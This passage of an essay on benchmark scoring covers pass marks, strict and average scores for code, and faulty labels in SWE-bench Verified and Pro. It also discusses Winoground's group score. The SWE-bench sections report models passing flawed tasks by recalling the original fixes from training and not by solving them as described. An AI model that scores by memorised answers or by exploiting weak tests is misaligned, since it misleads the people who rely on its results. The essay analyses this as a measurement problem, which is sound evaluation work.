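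Some failures may come from bad rewordings. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs judged that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. If 2% to 8% of rewordings changed the answer, a perfect model would get all five rewordings right on 66% to 90% of questions. That is an upper estimate of the damage, because a slightly altered question often keeps its answer. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions.

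They also report the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording, which they treat as a measure of knowledge the model has but can't reliably retrieve. This share can't fall as the tester adds wordings, and it may rise by chance. If a question has few plausible answers, a model whose answer keeps changing with the wording will eventually be right by luck.

The narrowest kind of group is a single prompt repeated unchanged. The repeats help identify random slips, but they can't show whether the model would handle a different input or wording.

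### Choosing a pass mark, or using all of them

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, plot the score at every pass mark instead of choosing one. They put the answer options of each multiple-choice question in ten different orders and calculate the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a given fraction of those orders. They call this Minimum-Consistency Accuracy. It has the same form as C@T, with a question in place of a task and its orderings in place of inputs.

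The pass mark can change which model looks better. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model with extra medical training, averaged 65.9% over the ten orderings of the answer options. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model, averaged 56.8%. But the general model answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in all ten orderings, and the medical model only 33.2%. A hospital that chose by average accuracy would pick the model that more often changed a right answer when the options were reordered.

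The plot also shows how average accuracy and C@T are related. Suppose a model scores 75% on a task. It passes the task at every mark up to 75 and fails at every mark above that, so over all the marks from 0 to 100 it passes three-quarters of the time. The same reasoning applies to any score μⱼ between 0 and 1:

∫₀¹ 1(μⱼ ≥ c) dc = μⱼ

The area under the whole curve equals the mean task score. If the tasks are of equal size and scored by accuracy, that mean is average accuracy. Average accuracy therefore gives every pass mark equal weight, so going from 5% to 15% on a task counts for as much as going from 85% to 95%. This weighting is right for a company that pays a clerk to correct each mistake, but not for the camper, who has no use for a model at either 5% or 15%.

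Cavalin and colleagues combine the area and a measure of how close the curve is to a perfect model's into a single index. The index is harder to interpret than the curve, and they leave improving this to future work. A tester who has to report just two or three numbers could give the average and C@T at the pass marks that matter to the model's users.

### Programs that must pass every test

Coding benchmarks usually have a pass mark of 100%. The task description is a programming problem, the model writes a program, and hidden tests run it on many inputs. The program is the decision function, so the model writes it once and the computer applies it to every input.

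In 2021 Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues released APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, and scored models on it in two ways. The test-case average is the mean share of tests that a program passes. Strict accuracy is the share of problems on which the program passes every test. GPT-Neo, the best model they tested, had a test-case average of about 10% and a strict accuracy of about 1%. The average could show progress when models almost never wrote a correct program.

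Testers still use both kinds of score. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives a model a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the grade is the fraction of tests passed, but a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. Each test must fail on a dummy program before it enters the benchmark. This keeps out tests that a useless program would pass, much as a tester can remove yes-or-no tasks that a constant answer would pass.

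A pass mark of 100% is easier to justify for code than for reading, because an ordinary program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, and its user may not know which input that is. But a perfect score means only that the program passed the tests someone has written. HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, which increased the number of tests about 80-fold. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered these automatically to make many more, and used corrected reference programs to compute the expected outputs.

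With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, which put it behind Phind-CodeLlama, an open model whose score fell from 71.3% to 67.1%. Extra tests can raise or lower a test-case average, but they can never raise a strict score on the same programs. Strict scores from different sets of tests are therefore not comparable.

The researchers then cut the enlarged set to about 16 tests per problem, choosing tests for the code they exercised and the wrong programs they caught. The small set found faults nearly as well as the full one. This supports the view that the choice of inputs matters most, although the researchers needed a very large set of tests to find the few useful ones.

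### How wrong labels lower a perfect score

While building EvalPlus, the researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs. Reference answers for text tasks contain errors too, and a strict pass mark increases their effect.

Suppose that 5% of reference answers are wrong, scattered at random, and that a perfect model answers every input correctly. The tester marks it wrong wherever the reference is wrong, so its average accuracy is 95%. On a task with 20 inputs, the chance that all 20 references are right is

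0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A perfect model would therefore get full marks on only 36% of tasks. It would get at least 18 right on 92% of them.

| Wrong reference answers | All 20 right | At least 18 right | At least 15 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 36% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 68% | 99% |

This is a good reason to set the pass mark for text at 90 rather than 100. A mark of 90 gives less protection against wrong references if the score within a task is F1. In that case only one mistake is allowed on the waterfall question, so a perfect model would pass it only 74% of the time. Wrong references may partly explain why ZEST's human tester passed only 42% of tasks at a mark of 90.

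Wrong labels distort the score less when they are concentrated in a few tasks. If the labellers misread one task description in twenty and labelled everything else correctly, a perfect model would still get full marks on 95% of tasks. A tester should therefore check how the errors are spread across tasks as well as how many there are. A lower pass mark that allows two mistakes for wrong labels also lets a model pass a task with two mistakes of its own.

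Wrong references can raise scores too. On a yes-or-no task, a model that makes the same mistake as the labeller gets credit for it. If a model scores well above what a perfect model would, it is probably repeating the labellers' mistakes, either because it shares their habits or because it saw the answers in training.

### SWE-bench Verified

Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers began using in 2024 to compare models. A model reads a description of a fault in existing software and changes the code. One set of tests checks that the change fixes the fault, and a second set checks that everything else still works. The change has to pass every test in both sets. Averaging over the tests would be misleading, because a model that changed nothing would pass every test in the second set.

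*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
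| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The tests require a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a program that reads the hints correctly fails if its function has a different name. Another problem's description covers one fault in a mathematical function, while its tests come from a change that fixed three.

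The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still higher than the earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a correct guess that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1, which it had probably learned from public material in training.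 When tests are faulty and the pass mark is 100%, a model that has memorized the original fix can outscore one that correctly solves the problem as described.

### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Groups of five engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

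The engineers named the opposite fault, tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks. Subtracting these from the 34.1% they found broken leaves 24.7% that were unfair to a correct solution in some way. A model that solved every fair task and none of the unfair ones would score about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They must have passed unfair tasks making up at least 5% of the total, by guessing the hidden requirement, working it out from the surrounding code or remembering it.

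Auditing only the failures isn't enough, because weak tests can accept wrong solutions. Removing tasks that models fail for bad reasons raises the scores but leaves in the tasks they pass for bad reasons. Suppose a model solved 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and none of the 82 faulty ones. Deleting those 82 would raise its score from 80% to 96% without anyone having checked the 400. FormInv's method of flagging rewordings that most models get wrong has the same gap.

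Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should include the results of an audit and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would show how much the faulty tasks affect each model's score. For a whole-task test, the auditor should also check a random sample of the passes.

### When a group score understates ability

Faulty labels make a perfect model look worse than it is. A strict grouping rule may do the same even when every label is right. The best-known dispute about this concerns *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an image benchmark of 400 groups, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions in a group contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and each fits one of the photographs. A model receives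 one caption and one photograph at a time and scores how well they match.

The text score gives credit if the model prefers the right caption for each photograph. The image score gives credit if it prefers the right photograph for each caption. The group score requires both. If s₁₁ and s₂₂ are the scores of the two correct pairings, and s₁₂ and s₂₁ those of the incorrect ones, the model gets credit when

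min(s₁₁, s₂₂) > max(s₁₂, s₂₁)

The two correct pairings must therefore be the top two of the four. There are six ways to choose two from four, all equally likely if a model scores at random, so the chance level is 1/6. For the text or image score alone, it is 1/4. Thrush and colleagues scored groups because earlier work on similar pairs of sentences had found that scoring each sentence separately overestimates a model. None of the models they tested did much better than chance.

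Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score asks for too much. They give credit if the correct matching has a higher total than the incorrect one:

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

In the example below, the two rules disagree.

| Caption | Photograph of a mug in grass | Photograph of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.70 | 0.60 |

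The model gives the right caption the higher score for each photograph. But for the caption about grass in a mug, it scores the wrong photograph higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, so its group score is 0. The correct matching has a total of 1.50 and the incorrect one 1.20, so the model gets credit under the new rule. The model seems to give the first photograph high scores whatever the caption, perhaps because the picture is clearer. Adding a fixed amount to both of a photograph's scores changes both totals equally, so this kind of bias doesn't affect which matching has the higher total.

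The change made a large difference. SigLIP-B16 in the table is much smaller than GPT-4.1 and was built to score how well images and text match. MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap are benchmarks with the same format as Winoground.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, group score | GPT-4.1, matching | SigLIP-B16, group score | SigLIP-B16, matching | SigLIP-B16, matching without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 69.75 | 91.38 | 10.25 | 67.00 | 44.38 |
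| MMVP-VLM | 68.15 | 88.52 | 22.96 | 81.48 | 39.63 |
| ColorSwap | 91.08 | 97.42 | 30.33 | 88.00 | 88.00 |

Part of the rise is due to the easier rule, since random scores produce the correct matching half the time. To allow for this, we can measure how much of the distance from chance to 100 a model covers. On Winoground, GPT-4.1 covers 64% of it by the group score and 83% by matching. SigLIP-B16 is below chance by the group score and covers 34% by matching. So both models had some ability that the group score missed, but less than one would infer from the raw scores.

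Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38 as the first result on Winoground above the estimated human score of 85.5. The comparison is unfair to the people because their 85.5 is a group score, not a matching score. They saw one photograph and one caption at a time and answered yes or no. Every group that passes under the group score also passes under matching, so matching could have raised their result but not lowered it.

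The researchers reply that a model can turn a correct matching into a correct group score. It picks the best matching for each group, then trains on that matching until its scores agree, without ever seeing the right answers. They also repeat the process, starting with the matchings the model is most confident about, and this raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67.00 to 72.50. But this training changes the model that the tester set out to measure.

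A more basic objection is that matching uses extra information: which two photographs and two captions belong together, and that each caption goes with exactly one photograph. The last column of the table addresses part of this objection. There, the researchers removed the groups and had SigLIP-B16 match all the photographs in a benchmark to all the captions at once. Its score fell by about a third on Winoground and by half on MMVP-VLM, but stayed the same on ColorSwap. These figures count single photographs rather than groups, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other columns. Still, much of the success on Winoground and MMVP-VLM seems to depend on the grouping. Even without groups, matching still requires each photograph to have a different caption.

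A model sometimes needs to see all four items in a group together to have a fair chance. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) point out that some captions describe both photographs, or neither very well, so the right answer is clear only when all four are compared. Other groups depend on a blurred detail or an idiom. The researchers found only 171 of the 400 groups free of such complications, and the models they tested did badly on those 171 too. They also trained small networks to compare two pairings side by side, using the internal representations of two older models, and these networks did no better than chance. So for some models of 2022, the strict rule alone doesn't explain the low scores.

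Whether matching is fair depends on what the user will know. It suits someone who has two photographs and two captions to pair up, but not someone searching a photo library with one caption, who will get the wrong pictures from a model that favours clear ones. In the waterfall example, matching would be like telling the model that exactly 8 of the 20 passages call for "Yes". The model could then rank the passages and answer "Yes" to the top 8 without deciding how much evidence is enough, but a hiker with a new pile of web pages can't tell it how many call for "Yes".
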